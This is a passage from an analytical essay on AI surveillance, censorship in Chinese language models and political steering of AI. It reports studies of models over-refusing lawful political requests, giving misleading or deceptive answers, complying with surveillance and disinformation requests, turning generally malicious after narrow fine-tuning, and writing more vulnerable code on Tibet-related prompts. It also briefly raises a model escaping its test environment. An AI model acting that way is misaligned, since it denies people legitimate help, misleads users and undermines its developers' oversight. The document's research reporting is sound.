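People have challenged police use of live facial recognition in court with mixed success. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watch list and where to place the cameras. Shaun Thompson brought a later case after the Metropolitan Police's software confused him with his brother in February 2024. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The force had tightened its policy by the time the High Court dismissed his case in April 2026, and the court found that the revised policy constrained officers enough.

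A false match in a facial recognition search of recorded images can get someone arrested, not just questioned in the street. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, and held him for nearly ten hours after such a search wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police acknowledged that bias in the software may have contributed. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited five forces and found that they complied better when scanning live crowds than when searching recorded images.

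In the UK, limits on police facial recognition have mostly come from a patchwork of general laws and police policies. Essex Police paused its use of the technology in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures and said it was ready to resume. On 4 November the government promised a dedicated law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes an independent body to monitor the police and enforce standards. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, this body could pause deployments, and forces would have to show independent evidence that their software does not discriminate.

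Campaigners object that the law is arriving after facial recognition is already in use. In Big Brother Watch's *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition*, Jasleen Chaggar complains that the UK government sat on thousands of critical responses for over six months while the technology spread to stations and supermarkets. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that the government also intends to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement", although many consultation respondents wanted it used only in exceptional cases.

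Britain therefore passes the first test fairly well and the second and third in part. It has not come close to removing the system, perhaps because most of the public doesn't want it to. If so, that doesn't count against British democracy, since the test is whether voters could remove the cameras if they chose to. It is harder to say whether the majority, who are rarely stopped, will protect the people who are.

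### Amsterdam's abandoned fraud model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system, SlimmeCheck ("smart check"), for deciding which welfare applications needed a fraud investigation. In early tests, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers adjusted it and tried it on real applications in 2023. According to MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the bias then reversed, and the model wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals and women. It also performed worse than the caseworkers it was supposed to help, and the city dropped it.

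SlimmeCheck passes all four tests. The city let outsiders evaluate the model, published the results and had a human process to compare it with. Sania and colleagues suggest that setting a standard before a pilot makes it easier for officials to cancel a project without embarrassment. Cancelling SlimmeCheck was also easier because no police force had come to depend on it and the city had built it in-house, so there was no supplier to lobby to keep a contract.

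The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because a risk model treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The scandal took years to come out. The government resigned over it in January 2021, but the prime minister's party won the election two months later. Courts did more to restrain SyRI, a system that combined government records to find likely fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped its use because it violated the right to private life.

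The Netherlands is the only one of the six countries that V-Dem rates a liberal democracy, and the only one where officials formally dismantled the system. This is weak evidence that liberal democracies restrain surveillance, because it is a single case and a small pilot is much easier to cancel than a national camera network.

### What American law leaves open

For decades, American courts held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect information people voluntarily give to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for location records from mobile phone networks. It held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of these records because they reveal so much about a person's life.

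The US Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Police in Virginia had found Okello Chatrie by asking Google which phones were within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of a robbery. The court held that getting his location data was a search. Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* explains that the ruling settles two questions *Carpenter* left open, by covering data held by a technology company as well as a phone network and by making no exception for short periods.

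The decision may not free Chatrie, even though he won the argument about privacy. The police already had a warrant, and the justices left it to lower courts to decide whether that warrant was specific enough. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that the opinion would not affect the outcome of the case (Fritze, 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*). A trial judge had earlier found the warrant unconstitutional but still allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith.

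Cameras in public places are a separate problem, because courts have traditionally held that people have little privacy on a public road. A single photograph of a car reveals almost nothing, but 87 of them start to resemble the location records in *Carpenter*. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Tokson (2025) argues that courts judging AI camera systems should assume that police will use them everywhere and aggressively. He would let police search recordings after someone reports a serious crime, but not let the software look for crimes by itself. Otherwise it could find grounds to arrest almost anyone for a minor offense like jaywalking, and officials could use political reasons to decide whom to arrest.

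Government agencies can also avoid a warrant by buying data. Phone apps and advertising companies collect people's locations and sell them to brokers, who resell them. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it buys. *Chatrie* concerned data that police compelled Google to hand over, so it doesn't clearly close this gap. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill that would close the gap, but the Senate did not take up the bill.

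Foreign intelligence is the other large gap. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants, and those foreigners have few ways to challenge this. The government also collects what Americans write to them, and the FBI can search the results for an American's name. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people arrested in the protests after the police killing of George Floyd and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2024 a House proposal to require a warrant to search for Americans' communications failed on a 212–212 tie.

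Both gaps matter more now that language models can read whatever an agency buys or stores, because a shortage of analysts no longer limits surveillance of people the law doesn't protect.

### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to respond to a terrorist threat or an imminent danger to life, and to look for suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. The police then need permission from a judge or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours.

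The Act's rules are much looser for searching recorded images, which it treats as high-risk rather than forbidden. Its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. But most of the surveillance that led to punishment for Moscow's protesters involved recordings, and a protester may fear being identified the next morning as much as being identified on the spot. The Act also exempts national security completely.

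In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest that June despite a ban. Opponents had good grounds to challenge the law under European rules, but those rules did not stop a government with a large majority from passing it.

### Immigration enforcement

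In the United States, non-citizens are the most exposed to AI surveillance and have the fewest ways to resist it. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose people to deport and track their cases. ICE officers also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people from a photo of their face. According to an internal document published by the news site 404 Media, people can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of American citizens.

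The government has also used AI to screen people for their political opinions. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using it to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. This resembles what critics fear from authoritarian governments, since a foreign student who criticises Israel online can't know how the software will classify the criticism. A federal judge ruled that September that officials had unlawfully targeted non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech, but the ruling was about the policy rather than the software.

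Immigration enforcement also uses local surveillance data. Flock says it has no contract with ICE, and it paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies in 2025, but federal agents can still ask a willing police department to run a search for them. Officials in Dayton, Ohio, found that their city's data had reached ICE. The council of Ithaca, New York, voted to end its Flock contract after federal agents used the system without the city's permission. Cleveland kept its cameras but restricted searches related to immigration.

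Reporters and city councils have discovered a good deal about these systems. The results on the other three tests are worse, at least for the people ICE is looking for. They can't vote, and many are afraid to go to court. If ICE deports someone because of a false match, a later ruling may come too late to help. American citizens have more legal protection, but an officer who trusts the app over a birth certificate can still detain them.

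### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One recent limit on government surveillance came from a company, Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the American military under contracts that prohibited mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "all lawful uses". When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the restrictions, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company in February 2026 of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

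Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the law in her case defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage government systems. Lin also found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI.

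On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone who could disrupt or manipulate the technology, whatever their motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. They also rejected the claim that the Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

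Both rulings still stood at the end of September. The Pentagon could continue removing Claude and bar its contractors from using it in work for the department, while the rest of the government could still buy it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

A serious democratic argument supports the Pentagon's position. Voters did not choose Anthropic, and many people would rather have elected officials decide what the military may do, within laws passed by Congress. But "lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance while agencies can legally buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. If Congress closed that gap, protection from surveillance would depend much less on the terms of a company's contract.

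The dispute also shows how little a single supplier can do to restrain surveillance. The Pentagon can buy another model, or run an open-weight one without anyone's permission, and Anthropic's restriction did not cover surveillance of foreigners. Still, the company refused in public, sued the government and won one of its cases, which would be very hard to imagine in China. The public also learned from the refusal what the Pentagon was asking for, and that may have mattered more than the restriction itself.

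### When the checks themselves weaken

All four tests depend on courts, legislatures and newspapers continuing to work. Democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of those institutions, makes that uncertain. A more repressive government that wins office inherits the existing cameras and databases, along with trained staff and signed contracts, and may have to change only the watch list.

Tax records provide an example that involves little or no AI. For decades the US tax authority encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns and promised to keep their information confidential. In April 2025, under a new administration, it agreed to give ICE the addresses of people facing deportation, who had no say in the decision. It later handed over tens of thousands of addresses. A federal judge halted the sharing that November, but the ruling couldn't undo any use ICE had already made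 of them.

This worry is more than hypothetical in the United States. As described earlier, V-Dem's latest ratings no longer place the country in the top category of democracies, because checks on the president have weakened rather than because elections are unfair. Those checks matter most for limiting surveillance between elections. In Bright Line Watch's regular surveys of American political scientists, the rating of American democracy also fell, from 67 out of 100 after the November 2024 election to 55 the following February.

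Both measures depend on expert opinion, and the experts might all have become too pessimistic at once. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this objection to such ratings in 2024, before the latest American scores. They looked at more objective indicators worldwide, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a general decline. V-Dem's researchers replied that these indicators miss subtler kinds of backsliding and that they had found no evidence of their experts becoming harsher. The objection casts some doubt on the exact size of the American decline, but pessimism is unlikely to explain all of a 24 percent fall in one year.

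The Flock cancellations give some reason for optimism, because city councils, state governments and local voters removed cameras while the federal government was funding new ones. Politicians in both parties have supported restrictions. In Texas, a Democrat has proposed banning government use of plate readers, and a Republican, Brian Harrison, has proposed requiring a warrant and limiting their use to investigating violent crimes. Harrison blames his party's support for the cameras for some of its losses in the November 2026 elections. A federal system gives people many places to resist surveillance, and a president can't easily control them all.

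But local resistance works best against equipment that a city owns. It does much less about data that a federal agency has bought or copied, and a city has no power to delete photographs held by ICE. Deleting data early is one of the few safeguards that still helps after a change of government. A new government can order the police to keep license plate records for years, but in a state that deletes them after 21 days, it will inherit only three weeks of data on its opponents' travel.

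## Does AI built under authoritarian government learn different values?

A language model's politics come partly from its training, so they are harder to change than a police watch list, and anyone who downloads the model or builds a product on it gets them too. According to the values claim, this is how AI built under authoritarian rulers carries the rulers' values. Researchers have fairly good evidence that Chinese models distort or refuse to discuss much of what their government dislikes. There is far less evidence that this censorship affects anything else the models do, and some of the same censorship has turned up in American models.

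"Values" here means only the pattern in a model's answers and in which requests it helps with, whether or not the model believes anything.

### Three gaps

People who worry about a model's values may have any of three gaps in mind:

1. Between what the model does and what its developer intended.
2. Between what the developer wants and what the state demands.
3. Between what the state demands and what serves the people it governs.

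Misalignment, in which a model behaves differently from how its developer intended, can arise in any country. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe asking the Chinese model DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. It refused, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong. Probably neither the company nor the Chinese government wanted the model to withhold travel advice from tourists.

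The comparison with democracies depends mainly on the other two gaps. A Chinese company might want to sell a chatbot that answers every question, but it can't legally offer one to the public. If the company obeys the state completely, it closes the gap between them and passes the state's interests on to its users.

How much that harms users depends on how far what the state wants differs from what the people it governs want. Every government restricts some AI output, and most people support a ban on instructions for making nerve gas. There is reason to expect a wider gap under authoritarian government, because voters can't remove the officials who write the rules. But the gap is hard to measure, since censorship hides what people would want if they could discuss the rules freely.

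### How political demands get into a model

China's government tells companies what their models may not say and leaves them to work out how to comply. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system", as well as content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. Pan and Xu cite official figures showing that 238 services completed this process in 2024.

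In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee turned these duties into tests, and the national standard GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025, kept the main ones. A company must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. To pass, a company therefore has to produce a model that discusses politics acceptably instead of one that blocks the subject altogether. Many of the other risks in the standard, such as discrimination and leaks of personal data, would appear on a European list too.

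Companies can meet these demands at several points, starting with the training data, where they can leave out websites that carry forbidden material. In a 2025 enforcement campaign, China's internet regulator reported that the company Baichuan had stopped using "questionable data sources". A model can't easily repeat what was never in its training data, although it may make up an answer instead.

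Developers can next shape the model through fine-tuning, further training on examples of the answers they want. Staff can write approved answers to sensitive questions or reward the model for declining to answer. Like the effects of the training data, these changes become part of the model's parameters, so every copy has them.

Finally, a company can put separate software between the model and the user to check questions and answers. Baidu's Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a new topic and then deleted the conversation. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app watched it begin an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and then replace the text with an apology. In that case the model produced the forbidden answer, and only the filter blocked it.

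### What Chinese models refuse, omit and invent

A censored model can refuse a question, leave out important information, or give a false answer. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing.

Pan and Xu measured all three with 145 questions about Chinese politics. (Xu also wrote the study of the Golden Shield Project described earlier.) They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked nine models each question, usually 100 times. They tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025 and the other seven in 2023.

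When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 percent. The questions were chosen largely because China censors their subjects, so the rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation.

The models that refused most often did not mislead the most. Baichuan's answers were completely inaccurate about 8 percent of the time, within the 6 to 10 percent range of the American models, while DeepSeek's rate was about 22 percent. Asked about Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and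 said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". American models also make errors, so only the amount by which DeepSeek's rate exceeds theirs is a sign of censorship.

Pan and Xu think government regulation is an important cause, and they offer three pieces of evidence. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse. Asking in English instead of Chinese changed refusal rates less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one, so Chinese-language training data can't be the whole explanation. And ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 Measures took effect, refused least. That last comparison depends on one model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu say they have not shown cause and effect.

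Evidence from other authoritarian countries is thin. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models on questions about political figures and found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. It also notes that some apparent refusals happen because a model doesn't recognise the name. This is too little evidence to assume that models built in Saudi Arabia, for example, would behave like Chinese ones.

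### The same request in Beijing and Washington

Chinese and American models differ in many ways besides the government they were developed under, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared each model with itself. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and made three versions of each, changing only the city names and the word for the government. One version used Chinese cities such as Beijing and Shanghai, another used foreign cities such as Washington and Atlanta, and the third used invented towns.

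They then put these requests in English to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). They also tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B from China and Llama-3.1-8B from the United States.

| Share of requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
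|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi laid out a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for the Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. A model that was merely cautious would refuse all three versions of the request about equally often.

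The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people. They refused 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion, but 60 percent of requests to mobilise others. Even when the user wanted to support the government, refusals rose from 24 to 54 percent. Earlier research on Chinese social media, some of it by Pan, found the same priority among human censors, who left a lot of criticism online but removed posts that might bring crowds together.

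The models are less selective than those censors, refusing 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without trying to mobilise anyone. Liu and colleagues point out that such refusals also keep the government from learning from the complaints. The models could tell criticism from mobilisation, though. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three that never refused this task correctly labelled plain criticism 95 percent of the time.

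American models were also more cautious with requests set in China. This may be because organisers there can go to prison, or because of the models' training data, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The difference between Chinese and foreign settings was still nearly three times as large in the Chinese models.

Counting only refusals can badly understate censorship in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap in outright refusals between Chinese and foreign settings fell from 62 points to about 20. But the models dodged the request in 23 percent of their political answers, compared with 2 percent in English, for instance by recommending official channels or hedging until the help was useless. AI reviewers coded the Chinese answers and the coding is preliminary, so the exact figures may change.

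Comparing countries directly is less informative than these comparisons within each model. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models were especially likely to refuse harmful political requests, such as rigging an election, compared with other harmful requests. They were, and the difference between the two refusal rates was 18 points larger than in American models. But a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, and it disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were left out.

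### Washington's tests of Chinese models

The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, which CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models did. The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12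 percent of its Chinese ones.

CAISI has an interest in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and it tested DeepSeek under President Trump's AI Action Plan. Its report called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. That doesn't make its numbers wrong, and they are less dramatic than Pan and Xu's. But its questions were about Chinese narratives, so they can't show whether GPT-5 repeats American ones.

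CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Beijing company Moonshot. NIST describes the model as highly censored in Chinese, about as much as an earlier DeepSeek model, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models, including a later version of Kimi, often refused English requests about China. The findings seem to conflict, but CAISI checked answers for official narratives, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity. A company could let foreigners read about Chinese politics and still not want its model to help organise a petition in Shanghai.

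European governments have raised concerns about how Chinese AI models answer questions about their countries. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* quotes an Estonian warning that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda" when people ask about Estonia's security. If the warning is right, the censorship and propaganda extend beyond subjects that are sensitive inside China.

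### Downloaded copies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, have released many of their models as open weights. A downloaded model runs without the company's filters, so tests of DeepSeek's app and of its weights can give quite different results. Some of the censorship remains in the downloaded model because fine-tuning has changed its parameters.

Other developers can often train this censorship away. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Albergotti (2026) describes another case in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, one of DeepSeek's open models answered that there was no evidence they existed. A model that researchers had distilled from it, by training on DeepSeek's output, answered that evidence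 shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

This is good news for developers who look for the problem, but a business that builds a customer-service tool on Qwen has little reason to check its answers about Tibet. Pan and Xu mention similar concerns about GeoGPT, a Qwen-based chatbot for geologists, whose users might not expect any politics in it.

### State media in everyone's training data

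A government can also influence models it has no power to regulate, because companies everywhere train on text from the internet. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 articles that China's propaganda authorities had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. Those documents made up 1.64 percent of the collection's Chinese-language documents and were about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share with matches was as high as 24 percent.

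Blocking government websites would not solve this. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, because other people had copied the text all over the internet.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by giving Meta's Llama 2 additional training on different sets of Chinese documents. A version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

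Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, which probably made its answers easier to change than those of a large commercial model. Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which, and picked the one from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time. When an AI model judged the pairs, the figure was 84 percent for GPT-4o's answers and 88 percent for Claude Opus's. Waight and colleagues have since repeated several of the tests on newer models for a companion website, with broadly similar results.

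A more favourable answer isn't necessarily less accurate, because English-language writing about China has its own slants. The pattern also extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, but the Llama experiment shows how state media could cause it.

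Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have wanted this, so it is a case of a model differing from what its developer intended, even though a foreign government helped to cause it. According to Fortune (2026), there is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. But now that the method is public, Beijing could start doing so just by putting more text online.

American models can also end up enforcing foreign censorship laws. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a paper from the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, describes tests of ten models, eight of them American, in March 2026. The testers asked in English, from Australia, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The models refused 14 percent of requests about places such as Japan and the United States, but 34 percent of those about five countries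 that punish such criticism: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer criticising Thailand's king and cited the Thai law against insulting him, which does not apply in Australia.

The Board could not establish why this happens. State media may contribute, and so may safety training that teaches models to respect rules regardless of who made them. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. Safety training by a developer in a democracy can therefore end up helping a dictator.

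### Does censorship change the rest of a model?

A model that will not discuss Tiananmen Square may still be excellent at mathematics. An early assessment, ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, found that the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship. The more serious worry is that training a model to hide some facts could make it generally dishonest or more willing to help with repression.

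There is some reason to think that AI built under authoritarian government could learn different values. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This didn't happen when the examples explained that the flawed code was for a security class. Narrow training can therefore change a model's general behaviour, but it doesn't always, and it is unclear whether training a model to censor political topics would.

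The closest thing to a direct test comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 that code written by DeepSeek R1 had serious vulnerabilities 19 percent of the time in ordinary requests. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27 percent. CrowdStrike suggested that this could be an unintended side effect of the model's political training. But the result concerns only one model, and nobody has shown that this training caused the increase.

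Whether censorship makes a model dishonest may depend on how the company censors it. If developers removed every article about Liu Xiaobo from the training data, a model that calls him a Japanese scientist is guessing. If they kept the articles but used fine-tuning to teach the model to deny them, they trained it to deceive, and that deception is more likely to carry over to other subjects. Pan and Xu's figures don't show which of these happened. Researchers could test the effect by training two copies of a model that differ only in their censorship and comparing their honesty on unrelated subjects. No one appears to have published such a study.

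The evidence on repression conflicts. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on requests such as building surveillance systems and spreading disinformation. DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent of the direct requests, while Claude and ChatGPT refused all of them. In one answer, DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that punished people for joining unauthorised protests.

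Hall's results fit the idea that Chinese models are more likely to help dictators, but Grok, made by the American company xAI, also complied with half of the direct requests. Weak safety training would explain both results without reference to Chinese politics. When Hall hid the purpose inside a software project, all five models helped almost every time. Liu and colleagues tested models with 144 requests on similar themes and found that several Chinese models were among the most likely to refuse. AI models did most of the scoring in both studies, and neither set of results is final.

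The claim that censorship corrupts a model's wider behaviour is plausible enough to test, but for now it is mostly an inference and too weak to base policy on.

### Political steering in democracies

Critics of the values claim can point out that nobody elected the people who choose the values of Western models either. A few companies, most of them in or near San Francisco, write the rules and hire the people who grade the answers. These companies also tend to evaluate their own models. According to Fortune, Anthropic says that Claude scores 94 percent for political even-handedness on a test that Anthropic designed. Western models also do not always favour democracy. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines models for democratic or authoritarian leanings. An earlier summary of that work, *Testing the Authoritarian Bias of LLMs* (Jin, Strauss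 and colleagues, 2025), reports that up to half of the political figures that models named as role models were authoritarian.

Owners have changed their chatbots' political answers too. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's instructions had caused this, and blamed an employee for making the change without authorisation. Two months later Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates, according to the New York Times. In 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users found that it was producing historically inaccurate ones.

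US officials have also made political demands. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to be kept out. The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from four AI companies because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

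These demands show that a democratic government can also try to shape a model's politics, but they are much weaker than China's. The executive order covers models that the government buys, and a company can meet much of it by disclosing the instructions it gives its model. The company can still sell the public a chatbot that praises diversity programmes or ridicules the president, a choice that a Chinese company does not have. The pressure could still spread to public models, because building one model for everyone is cheaper than building a separate one for the government, and a company that wants federal contracts may avoid annoying the people who award them.

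### Finding out, objecting and switching

Users in either system find it hard to learn why a model answered as it did. China publishes its rules, but the companies' lists of forbidden questions aren't public. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, and xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after the South Africa episode. But users couldn't learn from any of this that state media had influenced an answer, and asking the model doesn't help much. The Oversight Board found that models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then mocked Donald Trump or King Charles on request. The Board wants companies to disclose government demands and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer.

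People in democracies have much more room to object. Reporters exposed the changes to Grok, and researchers can publish embarrassing tests of any model. Companies can fight the government in court, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. In China, a newspaper that published a list of everything Doubao refuses to discuss would probably be censored. Objecting to a private owner is less effective, because Grok's users can't vote Musk out and public criticism works only if he cares about it.

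The difference is greatest in how easily users can switch models. An American who dislikes Grok's politics can use ChatGPT instead. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and several American companies don't offer their models there. Chinese users can move between Doubao, Kimi and Ernie Bot, which may differ in how strictly they refuse, but all must satisfy the same regulator. Determined users can use a virtual private network, or run an open-weight model themselves if their computer is powerful enough. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek will answer some questions that DeepSeek's app won't.

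## Does authoritarian government make AI accidents more likely?

An AI accident is harm, or a near miss, that the developer did not intend. A model might break out of the isolated environment where engineers are testing it, or a company might release one without noticing that it can help people build weapons. A model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square is usually not an accident, because its developer usually intends it. One view is that authoritarian governments handle accidents worse because bad news travels slowly under them. The opposite view is that a strong central government can make companies more careful than competing private firms would be on their own.

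### How warnings get lost

Serious accidents often follow smaller ones with the same cause. To prevent the serious one, an engineer has to report the small failure, the report has to reach someone who can change the design, and other people who use the design have to hear about it. Engineers may not report a failure if they fear their managers will punish them, and managers may not pass the report on if they fear their own superiors. Secrecy and censorship keep the news from others who use the design. In 1975 a reactor near Leningrad partly melted down, and the Soviet ministry responsible kept the details from staff at other plants. A reactor of the same design exploded at Chernobyl 11 years later.

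Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley applied this kind of argument to China in a 2023 article for *Foreign Affairs*. In an extract published by their Washington think tank, CNAS (2023), they write that AI would not be the first time Beijing's haste invited disaster.

Companies in democracies hide bad news too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise suppressing dissent. A former employee who breaks such an agreement in the United States risks a lawsuit, but newspapers can still print what she says, whereas the Chinese government can remove the story as well as punish the source.

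### China's ceilings on accidental deaths

The best measurements of hidden bad news in China come from workplace and road accidents. In 2004 the central government gave each province "death ceilings", annual limits on various kinds of accidental death. Officials whose province exceeded a limit would find it harder to get promoted. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared each province's reported deaths with its ceilings.

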